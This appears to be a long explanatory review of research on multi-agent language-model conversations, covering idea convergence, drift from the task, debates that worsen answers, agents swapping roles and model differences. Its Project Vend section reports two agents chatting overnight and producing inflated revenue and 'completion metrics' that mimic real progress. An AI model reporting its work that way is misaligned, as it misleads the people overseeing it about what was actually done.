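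The proposals became too similar in many set-ups. Groups of early-career personas without a leader reached a Vendi Score of 8.1 (higher means more varied), while groups of experts from different fields reached 4.7. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality (8.5 against 7.9 out of 10), though DeepSeek-V3 itself gave the marks. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the Vendi Score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

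Chen and colleagues attribute convergence more to how agents interact than to the models. Letting each agent write down its ideas before reading the others' gave the discussion a more varied start, and splitting the group into subgroups made criticism last longer. This partly conflicts with Kong and colleagues, who changed the prompts, the group size and the software without a reliable gain and found the same plateau in a lone agent. The two papers' findings are closer than their conclusions, because Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 kept returning to a narrow range of ideas whatever personas and group structures they tried, which seems to be a limit in the model.

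They also found that ideas spread out within a discussion even as its centre stopped moving. The loss of variety appeared when they compared separate discussions. A group can therefore seem productive in a single transcript, even if it proposes similar things each time it is run.

Ideas can converge even when a model works alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o generated product ideas. Diversity dropped sharply when each idea came from a separate, fresh session, probably because each session was likely to produce one of the model's most common ideas. A model that can see its earlier ideas has a chance to avoid repeating them. In the same study, twice instructing an agent to make each idea bolder also greatly reduced diversity, apparently because it changed the ideas in similar ways.

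Communication can remove good variety after agents have produced it. In an example from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), three agents worked separately on a mathematical optimization problem and a fourth combined their results. The fourth agent chose a degenerate solution with the same value at every point and praised its "perfect consistency". But some loss of variety is part of making progress on a problem that has a best answer. In a debate from the same paper, an agent gave up its own approach for a standard one it had seen from another model, and its score improved.

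*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure and steer. Over several weeks, individual agents' posts became less diverse and different agents became more alike, although a minority stayed highly original. This extends the pattern beyond the laboratory to a far larger and messier setting. Lai and James Evans co-wrote both this paper and the study by Kong and colleagues, so the finding isn't independent confirmation. The agents also weren't in a closed loop, so some of the narrowing may come from what their users asked for.

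The best evidence on the other side comes from *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave teams of agents and teams of people six problems, such as plastic waste and employees leaving a company. Five human raters scored the ideas without knowing where they came from, and the researchers multiplied novelty by usefulness to measure creativity. The agents averaged 0.297 and the people 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. The agents' ideas were about as useful as the people's but much more novel.

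Teams of agents also beat single agents. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.253 alone and 0.298 in its best team set-up. This comparison somewhat favours teams, because the researchers chose the best of several team set-ups and had no such choice for single agents. Discussion helped GPT-4.1 much more than it helped o3, a reasoning model. When set to reason at length, o3 scored about the same under every form of discussion. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports a similarly modest gain for VirSci, a system in which groups of agents discuss research ideas. VirSci scored 5.24 for novelty, and a single-agent system scored 4.94.

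Hu and colleagues found that wide-ranging conversations tended to produce more creative ideas. In one highly rated discussion of plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. In a poorly rated one, they kept refining a single concept. So agents with a task can move through many topics, at least when the discussion is supposed to end with an idea.

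These results contradict the loss of diversity less directly than they seem to, because the raters judged ideas one at a time. An idea could earn a high novelty score even if the same model had proposed something close to it in another run. Kong's and Chen's teams measured how much texts differ from each other, which no single rating can show. A team of agents might serve a company well when it needs one good idea, but could return many versions of the same few when asked for fifty.

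## How long conversations lose their task

Agents can produce plenty of ideas and still drift away from the task in their instructions.

### Instructions as a share of the context

As a conversation grows, the instructions make up less and less of what the agents read. If the instructions take up 300 tokens and each message takes up 200, their share of the context after n messages is

300 / (300 + 200n)

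This is 60% after one message, 13% after ten and about 1.5% after a hundred.

The task can have a strong influence even when it makes up a small share of the context, because attention depends on what the tokens contain. A short instruction to answer in French can keep agents answering in French throughout a very long conversation. Messages about the task also help preserve it. A hundred messages about a library's opening hours add 20,000 tokens that keep the agents on that subject. The task's small share probably matters most once the messages have moved to another subject, because the context then contains much more text about the new subject than about the task.

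Recent messages also tend to set the subject, because an assistant responds to its partner's latest message. If one library agent ends a message about evening opening hours with a remark about poetry, the other will probably respond to the remark, and neither agent is responsible for checking whether the hours are settled.

An invented example shows how much such a check could help. Suppose each message has a 2% chance of taking the conversation off its task. If nothing brings it back, 64% of conversations are off the task after 50 messages. Halving the chance to 1% still leaves about 40% off the task. But if the chance stays at 2% and each later message has a 10% chance of returning to the task, only about 17% are off it after 50 messages, and the figure then stays at

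0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10)

Some evidence suggests that failing agents talk more and check less. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that handled requests for an airline and a shop, with another language model playing the customer. The study divided the conversations into overlapping sequences of three actions. In the failed airline conversations, 23.6% of these sequences were three replies in a row, without the agent looking anything up or changing a booking, compared with 9.1% in the successful ones. The difference was smaller for the shop, with 8.2% in failed conversations and 3.6% in successful ones. However, difficult requests could cause both the extra talk and the failure.

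Early messages can mislead a model too. Liang and colleagues cite experiments by Laban and colleagues (2025), in which performance fell by an average of 39% when models received a task piece by piece. Laban and colleagues attributed the fall to models answering too early and relying too much on earlier turns.

### Debates that make their answers worse

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) found that debates between agents drifted even when every prompt restated the task. Three agents with different expert personas, usually running on Llama 3.1 70B, discussed a problem for seven rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a message and the group voted on an answer. The agents saw only the previous round and its winning answer, so the drift can't have come from the instructions taking up a shrinking share of the context.

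Becker and colleagues define problem drift by its effect on the answer. They score the answer after each round against the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate the change:

FOCUS(r) = M(r) − M(r − 1)

Here M(r) is the score after round r. The changes between rounds add up to the last score minus the first, so a debate has drifted if its final answer is worse than its answer after the first round. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in rounds one to three give changes of 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to −0.1.

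This differs from the ordinary meaning of drift, since agents can make an answer worse while staying on the subject or improve it after a digression. The researchers also measured how similar the messages were in meaning to the task description, but this similarity had almost no correlation with the changes in score (0.024).

The rates differed greatly between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Debates that drifted at some point | Drifted debates that recovered |
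|---|---|---|
| Summarising, paraphrasing and translating | 74.6–88.6% | 8.5–19.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions on reasoning and knowledge | 6.6–15.5% | 18.5–45.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |

The first row needs some caution because almost any rewording changes the score of a summary slightly, and even a tiny fall counts as drift, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. If the score moved by random amounts in the six rounds after the first, up as often as down, it would still drop below its first-round value at some point in 77% of debates. But random changes would improve as many texts as they harmed, and the real debates harmed more texts than they improved. In translation, 70% ended with a worse score than after the first round and 13% with a better one.

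On multiple-choice questions, the losses were small overall. In StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the debates corrected 17% of the answers that were wrong after the first round and made 7% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy still fell by two percentage points because most answers had been right at first. In all ten sets of tasks, results got worse during debates more often than they improved.

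In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds, but they had to continue until the seventh. Each prompt asked them to improve the current solution, although they could reply that they agreed with it.

In one debate, agents translated a German sentence that calls a statement arrogant. They already had a good translation when one agent proposed replacing "statement" with "claim". Another preferred "assertion", and the agents also replaced "arrogant" with "presumptuous". The BLEU score fell from 56.59 out of 100 to 0, although many readers would accept either version. In another debate, the instruction was to repeat a question about the actor who played Gandalf and then answer it. The agents did this correctly in the first round, but then added a heading and details about two versions of the character, which broke the instruction.

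Eight people labeled the problems in 170 excerpts from drifting debates, and could assign several problems to one excerpt. The most common was lack of progress (35%), which covers repetition and circular discussion. Poor feedback (26%) includes both excessive criticism and excessive agreement, and lack of clarity (25%) includes overanalysis and insignificant changes. Only 21% of the excerpts were off topic or didn't follow the instructions.

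Lack of progress can lower the score only if the answer also changes. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents with nothing new to add start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse. The translation debate fits this explanation. However, the raters saw only the round in which the score fell and the round before it, so they could easily have missed a slow change of subject. They also didn't examine debates that kept a good answer, which may have been just as repetitive.

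As a remedy, the researchers added a fourth agent that used the same list of problems to give feedback after a drifting round. They compared this with deleting the round and rerunning it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, an average of 49 out of 373 debates drifted without a remedy. Feedback reduced this by 19%, to 39.7, and rerunning the round reduced it by 27%, to 35.7. The paper's headline figure of 31% applies to agents running on a weaker model.

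In this test, the program used the correct answers to decide when to step in. This made some improvement very likely, because a second attempt could fix a mistake and the program never retried a round that had gone well. Without the correct answers, another model had to detect the drift. It caught 57% of the drifting cases, but 85% of its alarms were false.

Even with this poor detector, feedback reduced the loss of accuracy over seven rounds from 3.66 percentage points to 0.08 for agents using Qwen2 7B. For Llama 3.1 70B, rerunning the round worked better, reducing the loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. Stopping after the first round would have avoided these losses with much less computation, but it would also have prevented the improvements that some debates made later.

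### A Designer and a Programmer

Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) let agents continue for much longer in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*. A Designer made suggestions, and a Programmer had to reply only with C code. Their task was to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci", after the sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers tested 12 pairings of seven open models for up to 10,000 iterations. They ran each pairing twice and saw no substantial differences between the runs.

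Only one pairing, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, had a correct program at the start and kept it to the end. Three others started with a correct program but lost it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations and never produced another. The remaining eight never had one. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are somewhat subjective because the vague task allows many different games.

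The correct program always came from the Programmer, and the Designer usually started the drift by bringing up a related subject. This fits their jobs, since the Designer still has to suggest something after the program is finished. Fibonacci numbers made up only 28% of the topics the researchers counted. Another mathematical topic, binomial coefficients, made up about 25%, as did C header files.

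The original task may also have dropped out of the context completely. Basu and colleagues describe their limit of 4,096 tokens as enough for the whole history, but at 200 tokens per message, it holds only about 20 messages. If the limit applied to what the agents read, the software must have left out earlier text in most of these conversations.

The study also shows how a common measure of collaboration can give copying a high score. The researchers used BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score, to measure how closely the Programmer's message matched the Designer's previous one, and they treated a high score as a sign that the two agents were on the same task. But if the Designer writes "Ask the player for the next number" and the Programmer answers with C code that does so, the score is low because the two messages share hardly any words. If the Programmer just repeats the Designer's sentence, the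 score is a perfect 1.0.

Several pairings settled at a score of exactly 1.0. The researchers call this echoing, a word that other studies use for an agent adopting its partner's role. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated themselves for 9,730 iterations without producing a correct program. Miroslaw Staron, one of the researchers, calls high scores a red flag in mismatched pairs in the blog post *What are you talking about* and recommends watching for repetition and drift while the conversation runs.

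Copying doesn't prove that a conversation has failed either, because the successful pair repeated itself for 7,655 iterations. The agents had probably finished, and the software kept asking for replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition may sometimes refine a solution, but that wouldn't explain exact copies, which leave the solution unchanged.

Choosing pairs by whether their code compiled would also have picked the wrong ones. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, each paired with itself, wrote C code that always compiled, but neither pair produced a correct game. The successful pair had a compilation rate of 3.29%, because most of its messages contained instructions for compiling and running the program instead of code.

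The experiment is too small to show which models work well together. It used one task, and only the successful pair used the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The other pairs used versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so the successful pair may have done better because the larger model was better at the task.

### Repeated steps and missed endings

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. In 1,642 recorded runs, repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%, and leaving the assigned task made up 7.4%. So agents more often continued without making progress than moved to another problem.

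These are shares of all the failures found, so they don't measure how likely a run is to loop or drift. The models are also old, and include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The newest of these is from early 2025. Newer models may fail less often or have a different mix of failures.

Repeated steps are not always a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST categories to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent that runs the same test after each change to a program repeats a step but learns something new each time.

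Without a comparison to successful runs, a list of problems in failed runs can't show which ones caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because its catalogue comes only from conversations that ended with an incorrect answer. It allows several labels for one conversation, which makes sense because causes can interact. For example, an agent may miss the point where it should stop, start repeating itself, and then change a correct answer.

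### A shop that drifted overnight

Agents can drift from their task even when they have real work and regular sales figures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel.

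Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final response" confirming that everything was complete. Anthropic points out that these conversations resemble the blissful ones between two Claudes.

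These messages still looked like business reports. Cash reported a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes and a rise from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius turned this into a list of "completion metrics" and added that it had written 27 notes. A program that checked for words about revenue or completed work could have classified the conversation as progress.

The case shows that having a task doesn't always prevent this kind of drift. The agents probably had fewer customers at night, and so less new information, but Anthropic didn't test whether this caused the drift or report how often such nights occurred. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", but it didn't give the wording or compare similar periods before and after the change, so it is unclear what made the difference.

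### Digression, stalled work and the wrong problem

If the library agents discuss bus timetables, learn that the last bus leaves at ten past seven and therefore move closing time to seven, the digression was productive. If they keep rewording the case for evening opening, their work has stalled, even though every message is on topic. If they plan a complete programme of poetry evenings, they are making progress on the wrong problem.

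A measure of topic would favour the stalled agents over those discussing buses. A measure of activity would favour the poetry programme, which contains new decisions, dates and perhaps a budget. To tell the three apart, an observer has to compare the state of the original task before and after the exchange:

| Kind of exchange | What the agents produce | Effect on the original task |
|---|---|---|
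| Productive digression | A fact or decision from outside the immediate subject | It settles an open question or changes the plan for a good reason |
| Stalled work | New wording for old points | None |
| Work on the wrong problem | New facts, decisions or products | None, or the existing answer gets worse |

This comparison requires a list, written at the start, of the requirements for finishing the task. For the library, these might be two evening openings a week and no more than 40 staff hours. Every ten messages, someone could check which requirements the current plan meets and what has changed since the last check. Ruling out an option should also count as progress, even when no new requirement is met. For example, if the agents work out that opening six days a week would take 48 staff hours, they have one fewer plan to consider.

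Agents' own claims of progress are weak evidence, as Claudius's completion metrics show. Calculations, test results or sources that someone else can check are better.

The value of a digression may become clear only after it ends. Some of the debates in Becker and colleagues' experiments recovered from a drop in score, so stopping at the first drop would have ended some useful discussions. Saving the best answer so far makes waiting less risky. If the software had saved the first program and replaced it only with a better one, the three pairs that lost a correct Fibonacci game could still have delivered it.

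The software would need a way to determine which version is better. A test can show whether a program runs as required, and arithmetic can show whether a plan fits into 40 staff hours. Such a check is much harder to write for a summary or a translation, the kinds of task where the debates drifted most often.

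## Whether different roles keep agents apart

If two copies of a model agree too easily or drift off topic together, an obvious remedy is to give them different roles. In a library, for example, one agent might be the treasurer and the other a branch manager. This helps only if the agents stay in their roles and the roles lead them to contribute different things. The treasurer may start to argue like a manager, or it may sound like a treasurer in every message but add nothing the manager couldn't have written.

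### What a role can change

A developer creates a role by writing instructions and sometimes by setting up the software differently for each agent. The instruction "You are a cautious treasurer" mainly affects tone. Telling the treasurer to keep the plan within budget gives it a goal, and showing the wage figures only to the treasurer gives it private information. The developer can also allow it to object, or give it a power, such as a tool that approves the final plan.

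Giving agents different roles doesn't change the underlying model's weights or its habits from post-training. If the model tends to give Monday as a library's busiest day when it isn't, the agents playing the treasurer and the manager will probably both make that mistake.

Private information should therefore matter more than character. If only the manager has the visitor counts, which show twelve people on a typical Saturday morning, the treasurer can't work out that number by reasoning. The treasurer can, however, think of costs without a cautious partner. Giving an agent a profession is closer to changing its character than to giving it private information, since an "expert in hydrology" knows only what the model already knows about hydrology. This may be why personas didn't reliably add variety in Kong and colleagues' experiments, and why Chen and colleagues' expert personas from different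 fields wrote less varied proposals than early-career personas.

### Customers that spoke for the hotel

Agents had already swapped roles in *CAMEL*. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in more than 2,500 conversations between agents with separate goals, private information and their own tools. In the hotel scenario, a customer agent had to book a room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It gained a point for every dollar below that limit and lost one for every dollar above it. Wi-Fi was worth five points, and breakfast and late checkout were worth three each. The hotel agent earned points for completing the booking, making a profit and selling extras. Neither agent could see the other's instructions.

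Echoing means an agent abandons its own role and adopts its partner's. One customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the offer and asked whether it could assist with anything else. Another, running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, was supposed to buy battery cells. When the supplier couldn't find them in its catalogue, the customer wrote a sales proposal offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

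Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of transaction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, 64–73% of conversations contained echoing, compared with 2–10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's rate was 17% when it bought industrial supplies and 58% when it bought a car. Reasoning before answering lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning didn't lower it further. In their written reasoning, the models rarely checked which role they were playing.

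Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which gives models much more practice at providing a service than at being the customer. Echoing was generally rarer in a medical consultation they tested, and they suggest that a doctor's clear authority over a patient helps keep the roles apart. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with a rate of 30% in the consultation and 11.5% in the sales conversations.

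The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, counting each agent's message and any tool use before it as one turn. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so slips tended to come late, perhaps when the deal was nearly done and the agents were only exchanging courtesies. At that point an assistant usually offers more help, which in this scenario is the hotel's job.

An agent that slips into the other side's role late in a negotiation may do no harm. One customer agent got a room for $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout, worth 21 points under the published scoring. It started writing as the hotel, welcoming a guest, only after the hotel had confirmed the booking. A car buyer gained from the confusion. Writing as though it were the dealer, it offered to include a $500 camera and bring the total down to $35,000. The dealer accepted, although its own price with the camera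 was $36,000. But the customer agent that had "saved the offer" agreed in doing so to pay $20 for late checkout, which turned a deal worth 15 points into one worth −2.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that outcomes varied widely within the same setup, but they don't compare the deals made by agents that echoed with those made by agents that didn't. Their results are good evidence that agents lose their roles, but much weaker evidence that this costs them money.

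About 93% of all runs ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in these. Completion is therefore useless as a warning sign, since every case of echoing they counted came from a completed run. The share of all echoing conversations that reached a deal is unknown, because the researchers didn't check the failed runs.

The exact rates also depend on which model labels the conversations. GPT-4o labeled which ones contained echoing, and people agreed with its labels on 91% of a sample of 150. But on another sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, while three other models flagged between 38% and 46%.

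### Reminding an agent of its role

The researchers first tried stronger instructions. The shortest version only named the role, the next described how a customer behaves, and the longest added that the agent was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. The effect varied between models and was modest at best. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed high with all three.

Reminding agents of their roles during the conversation failed. Every few turns, the program added an agent's role description to the end of one of that agent's earlier messages, which often increased the confusion. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, then copied the reminder into its reply, including the sentence "You are a customer agent." The result is weak evidence against reminders in general, because this one looked like part of the agent's own writing, and models copy patterns from their context.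 A reminder in the system prompt wouldn't have given the agent the same pattern to copy.

Having each agent state its role in every reply worked better. The agent had to write a short description of its role and then its message, and the program passed only the message to the partner. This probably helps because the role is the most recent text in the model's context when it begins the message.

The rate fell to 9% across 24 combinations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The test left out the Gemini 2.5 models, which couldn't reliably combine tools with this format, so the 9% isn't comparable with the 70%. The 9% may also be slightly too low. In the human check, about 13% of the conversations that GPT-4o flagged contained no echoing, and about 4.5% of those it didn't flag did. If those error rates also apply here, the true rate is about 12%.

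### Whose message is whose

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changed the conversation history each agent reads rather than its instructions. Chat models usually read each message with a label marking it as the user's or the assistant's. If two agents read the same transcript with the same labels, the labels are correct for only one of them. The other may mistake its partner's messages for its own and continue in the partner's role.

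Their program stores the speaker s and the content c of every message, then prepares a separate version of the history for each agent i:

(φᵢ(s₁), c₁), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ)

Here φᵢ(s) is SELF if agent i wrote the message and PARTNER if the other agent did. The words and their order stay the same. If the treasurer wrote a message about wage costs, that message is labeled SELF for the treasurer and PARTNER for the manager.

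Luo and Laban tested this on conversations between a client with a personal problem and a responder who listened. With an ordinary history, one client who was worried about money soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it offered the responder emotional support, and the responder thanked it. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations of client and responder. The table gives the average share of conversations with echoing, with the range across combinations in brackets:

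| Who judged the conversations | Ordinary history | Relabelled history |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 38% (9–82%) | 0% |
| A language model | 33% (4–76%) | 11% (3–24%) |

Both rows show a large improvement, but only one shows no remaining echoing. Annotators confirmed 97% of the cases the model had flagged with ordinary histories and none of those it had flagged with relabelled histories. The paper also describes the human check once as covering every relabelled conversation and once as covering only those the model had flagged. The claim that the method eliminates echoing therefore needs an independent test.

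Wrong labels also can't explain all echoing. In the hotel experiment, each agent had its own version of the history, and the published code treats each agent's earlier messages as its own. The customer agents still slipped into the hotel's role. Luo and Laban suggest two further causes: an assistant's trained habit of helping, and a feedback loop in which one slip becomes an example for both agents. Relabelling may weaken these effects, but it doesn't change the model's training.

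Relabelling also did less to preserve the client's character than to keep it in its role. The researchers asked each client about its values, its motivation and how it coped with stress, both before the conversation and at intervals during it. Relabelling made the later answers more similar to the first ones, but it reduced the embedding distance between them by only 0.006 to 0.042.

### Keeping the name but not the view

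An agent can also keep claiming its assigned role but lose the opinions that go with it. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) describes discussions between agents with assigned nationalities. In debates, an agent claimed the wrong nationality in only about one interaction in 2,000, usually just after another agent had mentioned a nationality that nobody in the group had. Some agents adopted the group's opinions, and others later expressed opinions that they hadn't held at the start and nobody had put forward. Checking only whether agents claimed the right nationality would not detect either change.

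*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that giving agents more detailed personas and prompting them to reflect showed promise in reducing conformity. It also found that conformity depended on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority.

A role can also make an agent's text recognizable without making the agent more useful. In the *SPASM* conversations, Luo and Laban took everything a client had written and found the other conversation closest to it in meaning. In eight of the nine combinations of models, the client in that conversation had the same persona at least 82% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. However, each persona had its own problem, such as taxes or retirement, so the subject alone may have been enough to identify it. Debates with known answers make it easier to test whether the difference improves decisions.

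### Agreeable and independent debaters

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used eight sets of instructions to vary how readily debaters agreed. At one end, a "troublemaker" is told to put accuracy first and not to change its views to please others. It is allowed to object but not told to. At the other end, a "peacemaker" is told to agree with the other agents even at the expense of accuracy. Agents running on Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B answered multiple-choice questions and debated them for five rounds.

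The researchers measured "disagreement collapse". They took the questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one agent was right, and calculated the share that did not end with every agent right. If two agents have 100 such questions and end up both right on 30, both wrong on 45 and still disagreeing on 25, the rate is 70%. The name is misleading for the last group, because it includes cases where one agent kept its right answer and the other kept its wrong one.

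Without personas, pairs of agents had a collapse rate of 55–63% on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Two agents that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have a rate of 50%.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini score how far each agent echoed others without giving reasons of its own. This score correlated at 0.902 with how often the agent abandoned a right answer. Some of that correlation is built in, because an agent that switches to its partner's wrong answer without explaining why raises both measures. The persona experiment is a better test of cause, because the researchers set the level of agreeableness themselves.

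These are the results for pairs on CommonsenseQA, as percentages of right answers:

| Pair | No personas | Worst personas | Best personas | No personas, but a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3 agents | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 | 86.65 |
| Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 | 86.49 |

The best personas added a quarter of a point for the two Qwen3 agents and about one point for the mixed pair. Some of this gain is probably luck, since each result is the best of at least 45 combinations. Neither pair reached the 85.50% that Qwen3 scored alone. Very agreeable personas lowered scores by more than the best personas raised them, and the Qwen3 pair did worst when both agents were peacemakers. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst personas reached 5.9 points.

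The paper recommends combining peacemakers with troublemakers, but its evidence for this is narrow. In a group of one Llama and two Qwen3 agents, a peacemaker with troublemakers did best on CommonsenseQA, but in the mixed pair, two troublemakers did best. A little agreeableness can help because an agent that never gives way can't adopt a better answer. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) cites earlier work in which groups combining "stubborn" and "suggestible" agents beat uniform groups, though it describes the research on personas as mixed.

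A judge helped both pairs more than any personas did. The judge has a different job from the debaters, since it reads the debate and chooses one of the answers. Two agents can't break a tie by majority vote, so part of the gain may come from the judge breaking ties. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed the results.

### Ordering an agent to object

A developer can go further and require agents to disagree. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) describes an early version that mostly used GPT-3.5. One agent proposed an answer, and a second had instructions to disagree with it and give reasons. A judge could end the debate after any round, and debates lasted at most three rounds.

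The researchers wanted to improve on self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer. They found that once a model was confident, it rarely came up with anything new, even when it was wrong. They tested self-reflection and debate on 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, someone who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3 averages 1.5 metres per second, not 2. GPT-3.5 answered 26% correctly alone, 27.5% after self-reflection and 37% after a debate.

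The debates also produced more varied translations than self-reflection did. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording, the two sides' versions scored 49.7, while versions from before and after self-reflection scored 19.3. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because debaters told to disagree are almost certain to use different wording.

More disagreement didn't always improve the results. Debaters told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time but didn't produce the best translations. The standard instructions instead told debaters that they needn't fully agree, because the aim was to find the right answer. Making debates continue after the judge would have stopped them also lowered the quality.

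The value of an objector depends on how often the first answer is wrong and how well the judge chooses. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the chance that the objector finds the right answer when the first is wrong, and j the chance that the judge picks the right answer when one side has it. If the objector always objects, the share of right final answers is

j × (a + (1 − a)c)

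With invented values of c = 0.4 and j = 0.8, accuracy rises from 26% to 44% on hard questions. On questions where 85% of the first answers are right, accuracy falls to 73%, because the judge rejects right answers more often than the objector corrects wrong ones. A better judge or an objector that is allowed to concede can avoid this loss. In the 2023 experiments, debates raised accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 87.3% to 92.1%.

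### Which roles carry a real difference

Agents with private information or separate goals have different things to contribute, while agents given a different tone mostly reword what they would have written anyway. Allowing or ordering agents to object falls in between. It can bring out a mistake that the model is able to recognise, but it adds no facts, and two instances that share a misconception may argue about other points without ever questioning it.

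However, private information keeps agents different only until they share it. If the treasurer and the manager each have five facts and share one per message, both know all ten after ten messages. Withholding facts keeps the agents different for longer but prevents them from using those facts together. Differences in goals can last longer, since the treasurer still has a reason to prefer the cheaper plan after everyone has seen the figures. But the echoing customers had private budgets and separate goals, and many still spoke for the other side.

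A role is firmer when the software enforces part of it. In the hotel experiment, a customer agent could claim to have confirmed a room, but only the hotel agent had the tool to book one. A similar limit could stop the customer agent from accepting a price above $150, whatever role it takes on in its messages.

None of these experiments changed information, goals and tone separately, so the case for differences in information and goals rests mainly on reasoning. A direct test could keep the library agents' characters the same in every run, but divide the wage figures and visitor counts between them in half the runs and show both agents everything in the other half. Another could vary only their goals. Comparing the finished plans would show whether the agents used these differences.

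## Whether different models keep agents apart

Agents with different roles still share their model's habits and blind spots, but agents that run on different models may not. Each developer chooses its own training text, sample answers and ways of judging them, so one model may praise where another objects, and one may get a fact right that another gets wrong. In the feedback model of warmth, a calmer partner was enough to stop an agent from escalating, and a second language model with the right habits could be that partner.

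Models with different names may still be similar, though. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and some train one model on another's outputs, as with the Qwen models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Mixing models also doesn't always help. Mistral and Llama fell into loops with each other, and combining three different models brought no clear gain in Kong and colleagues' experiment.

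### What each model does with a copy of itself

An informal catalogue posted online in February 2026 shows how much models differ when each talks to a copy of itself. In each 30-turn conversation, both agents had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and began with one of five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Most models ended in roughly the same way with all five openings. The GPT-5.2 agents designed systems and kept issuing new versions of them. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents drifted into strings of invented words. The Claude Opus 4.5 agents agreed that they had finished, exchanged empty messages, and then started discussing the silence.

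Changing the topic did little to change how the conversations ended. When GPT-5.2 agents started with a request to talk about climbing, they began with styles and grades, moved on to scripts for explaining why gyms grade their routes differently, and finished by repeating "Grades are local." The experimenter then wrote a system prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers and code, but by turn 22 the agents had still built a decision procedure in which one picks two words and the other returns a ten-minute task. With both the ban and the climbing topic, the agents stayed on climbing in three runs, though they analysed foot placement much as they had analysed systems.

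The catalogue also follows OLMo through versions saved during its post-training. The table combines two lines of the model, with about five conversations for each version:

| Stage of post-training | Typical conversation |
|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers, step 1,000 | Safety rules repeated with ever longer chains of postscripts |
| Imitating sample answers, step 6,000 | Whole messages repeated word for word, from every opening |
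| Learning from preferred answers | Programming tutorials and fantasy stories with a moving plot |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing and the vampire squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Sparse, meditative messages in four conversations out of five |

The released versions' conversations had no single typical ending. Five conversations are too few to separate neighbouring stages reliably, but the change from word-for-word loops to plots that advance is large. Versions with the same pretraining can therefore behave very differently in conversation. By the same reasoning, models from different companies could behave alike if their post-training is similar.

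Ko and Geiping measure such differences with their basin separation score, the distance ratio that can't fall below 1. The score ranges from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Subtracting 1 leaves the informative part, which is the average squared distance of the nearest other model's final messages from the centre of the model's own, divided by the same average for the model's own messages. This part ranges from 0.50 to 3.08.

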